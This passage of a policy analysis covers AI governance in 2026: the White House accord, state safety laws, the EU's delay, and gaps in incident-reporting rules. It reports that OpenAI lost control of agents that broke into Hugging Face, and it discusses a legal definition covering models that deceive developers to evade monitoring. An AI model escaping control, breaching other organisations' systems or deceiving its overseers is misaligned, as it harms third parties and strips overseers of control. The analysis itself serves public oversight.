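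Both outcomes are possible, but the critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the institute publishes nothing, because nobody outside the government could tell if officials changed a finding.

Federal oversight expanded in one way before the break-ins. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, though the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework.

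The federal government can also act forcefully against an AI firm when it wants to. The Financial Express mentions that in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A lack of legal tools therefore only partly explains why federal safety oversight is weak.

### Europe's delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to start in August 2026. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's admission. Some duties now begin in December 2027 and others in August 2028.

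The EU had settled the text of the delay before the crisis came, so the timing does not show that it ignored the crisis. The delay also has little to do with escaped agents, because the postponed duties concern uses such as hiring, and the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models remained in force. It is better evidence that a government can loosen rules before anyone has had to follow them, much as AI firms loosened safety thresholds that their models were about to reach.

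The same law also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The Grok scandal had drawn attention to such material that winter and probably helped the ban pass, but no crisis prompted the law's retreat.

### State laws without an accident

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI failed. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation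 Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

Newsom then convened a group of experts to recommend rules. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their work when he expanded a new bill, SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, though no accident had occurred in the meantime. Wiener succeeded because the governor's own experts had shaped his new proposal.

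He also made major concessions. SB 53 requires no outside audits, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it. This suggests that legislators can pass only mild laws without a crisis.

Illinois is a counterexample, since it went further than California without a disaster. Its SB 315 was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's admission.

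Legislators seem to have learned from one another. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and later amended it to use California's definition of a reportable incident. A sponsor who can point to a working law elsewhere depends less on the political pressure that a crisis creates. General worry about AI since 2023 may have contributed to the early laws, but no single event forced anyone to act by a particular date.

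### What followed the break-ins

The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". On 4 September they asked AI firms to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Congress did little before the November elections. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that most members were about to leave Washington until after the vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that firms could slow down without the government telling them to. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for immediate action. Yet Democrats also seemed ready to wait, since they expected to control at least one chamber in January and could write a stronger bill then.

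The White House accord came on 29 September. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document that National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* summarises as four layers of checks:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
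- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of findings.

The accord's layered approach closely follows how other industries use internal and external audit. Carrying it out would be a real change for a firm with weak oversight, but OpenAI had something resembling each layer before it signed. The accord does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, sets no penalties, and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance.

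The Biden administration had already obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI firms in 2023. The accord reached three years later, after a crisis, was more specific about audits and boards but still unenforceable. It may have some indirect legal effect. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) warns that congressional inquiries could reach companies that make public safety commitments, and a firm that falsely claimed to have an auditor could face a lawsuit for deceiving the public.

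On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says it has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The task force will also examine how the government learns of AI break-ins and how it could respond better with its existing powers. That review fits the summer's failures, but Clayton's main concern seems to be the race with other countries, since he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

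Five days before announcing the force, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The testing institute soon got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its funding stayed at $10 million.

Some official actions do have legal force. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it is weak evidence that the crisis prompted the agency to act. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

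| Action in late 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony, with a possible lawsuit |
| California's November lawsuit against OpenAI | Changes to safety practices, if a court orders them |
| House Democrats' request that five firms report incidents within 48 hours | Nothing until Democrats gain subpoena power in January |
| White House accord | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing yet, since its task is to recommend |
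| US–China channel for AI incidents, announced in September | Nothing |

In the two strongest entries in the table, officials use powers they already had before the break-ins. Australia's parliament also held a hearing, which can embarrass a firm but cannot by itself change how the firm trains its models.

The weaker actions don't change powers or budgets, so for now they are symbolic responses. They may still matter later, since a channel between Washington and Beijing could help in an emergency and the task force could recommend a reporting law.

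### Why an incident may never reach an overseer

California's SB 53 makes developers report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. The law's definition has four parts, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
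- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody died or was injured. Only the last part of the definition can cover an event without deaths or injuries, and it requires both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the threshold. New York uses the same definition, so its law would probably not cover a similar break-in either.

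SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, might have covered it. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this raised the risk of critical harm. Officials could have disagreed about the risk, but they would not have needed to wait for an injury.

The EU's high-risk rules also define a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified European authorities about Hugging Face. But the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

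GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations. It says legislators should require firms to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is when all the summer's break-ins happened. Independent investigators should examine the serious cases. They would need rules on what records a developer must keep and a more reliable way to trace an agent to the firm that runs it, and GovAI recommends both. It also wants developers to plan how they will fix each failure, and somebody to check that they do so and spread the lessons across the industry. Finally, it proposes trying out legal protection for firms that report early and candidly.

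That last idea is the most contentious, because a firm could use an early report to escape responsibility. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine hazardous industries and found that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, since people report less when they fear a fine. Aviation avoids this problem by sending confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator. Wei and Heim also warn that a regulator may not want to receive reports that make it look ineffective.

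AI could have a similar arrangement, with one body to receive confidential reports and another to handle serious violations. The American testing institute might once have been suited to receiving the reports, since it has technical staff and no power to punish. Firms may trust it less if its staff answer to the White House.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before its models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

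The proposal closely matches what went wrong in July, and the crisis clearly changed the company's public position. It would also be less of a burden for OpenAI than for many rivals, because OpenAI had begun requiring such monitoring for its most advanced work earlier that month. An independent investigation, which GovAI wants, would give outsiders more power over OpenAI than a duty to monitor itself would.

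### What public records can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often records of AI failures show evidence that oversight rules were followed. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, and removed events before 2020, deliberate misuse, scams and other unsuitable cases, which left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the reports and the database's labels for signs of compliance, such as words about monitoring or notifying the authorities.

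Outsiders, such as journalists, users and researchers, detected 95% of the incidents. The organisations' own monitoring found 24 incidents. Of those, 87.5% at least partly met the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The study's researchers found no sign of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the cases they counted as serious under the EU's reporting rule.

The study cannot show how often firms break the law. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were not in force during any of the incidents, because the EU had postponed them. News reports may also omit notifications that companies sent.

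Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database is biased towards incidents that outsiders discover, because companies rarely tell journalists about problems they find and fix privately. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those incidents were not necessarily harmful, but the difference shows that how incidents appear to be discovered depends heavily on who keeps the records.

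The comparison between internally and externally detected incidents is also partly circular, because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs that an organisation had monitoring. An organisation that found its own incident was therefore likely to score well, which accounts for some of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3%.

When an AI failure becomes public, the public record seldom shows that the company reported it to a regulator. A government that relies on that record will learn mostly about scandals, and its reforms will seem to follow scandals even if less publicized incidents would have justified them earlier.

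### Whether the United States was ready for reform in late 2026

González found that police reform becomes likely when a scandal unites public opinion while the opposition is strong. Applying her two conditions to American AI policy requires interpretation, since she developed them for elected leaders and police forces in Latin America.

The Democratic opposition was strong after the elections. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. The party also won six more governorships, for a total of 30.

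It is less clear that opinion was united. Most voters in the exit poll said AI and data centres affected their choice, but the poll didn't measure what they wanted done. Someone angry about electricity prices could give the same answer as someone afraid of escaped agents. However, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

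The best evidence of agreement on the safety of frontier models comes from politicians. Trump's adviser Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions on AI in September. Republican-led states such as Texas, Florida and Utah have passed their own rules for technology companies. But Republican leaders in the House still want to override many state AI laws.

If this reading is right, we would expect action on data centres before action on frontier safety. The first weeks after the election fit that prediction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from energy costs caused by data centres. No comparable vote took place on frontier models.

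The proposals for frontier models are more ambitious than anything the White House has offered. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate commerce committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require audits of work that uses AI to help build its successors. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to help investigate AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response.

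Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need roughly 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have.

An important difference from Buenos Aires is that Trump cannot run again, whereas Governor Duhalde gave in after his party lost because he still hoped to become president. Resisting will mainly hurt the Republicans who want to succeed Trump. His softer language after the election suggests that he noticed the result, but it falls well short of signing a bill.

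Congress can still act in the meantime. Starting in January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents, and Congress can give the testing institute more money through spending bills. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the chairs to ask how changes to the institute's name and staff have affected its independence. It also expects questions about recent cuts at the federal agency that helps defend infrastructure against cyberattacks.

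The states may move sooner, since Trump cannot veto their laws. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. In California, Wiener predicted in February that a requirement for outside audits could return under the next governor. The Justice Department can sue to block such a law, but Lotz reports that Amodei, whose company the law would bind, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.
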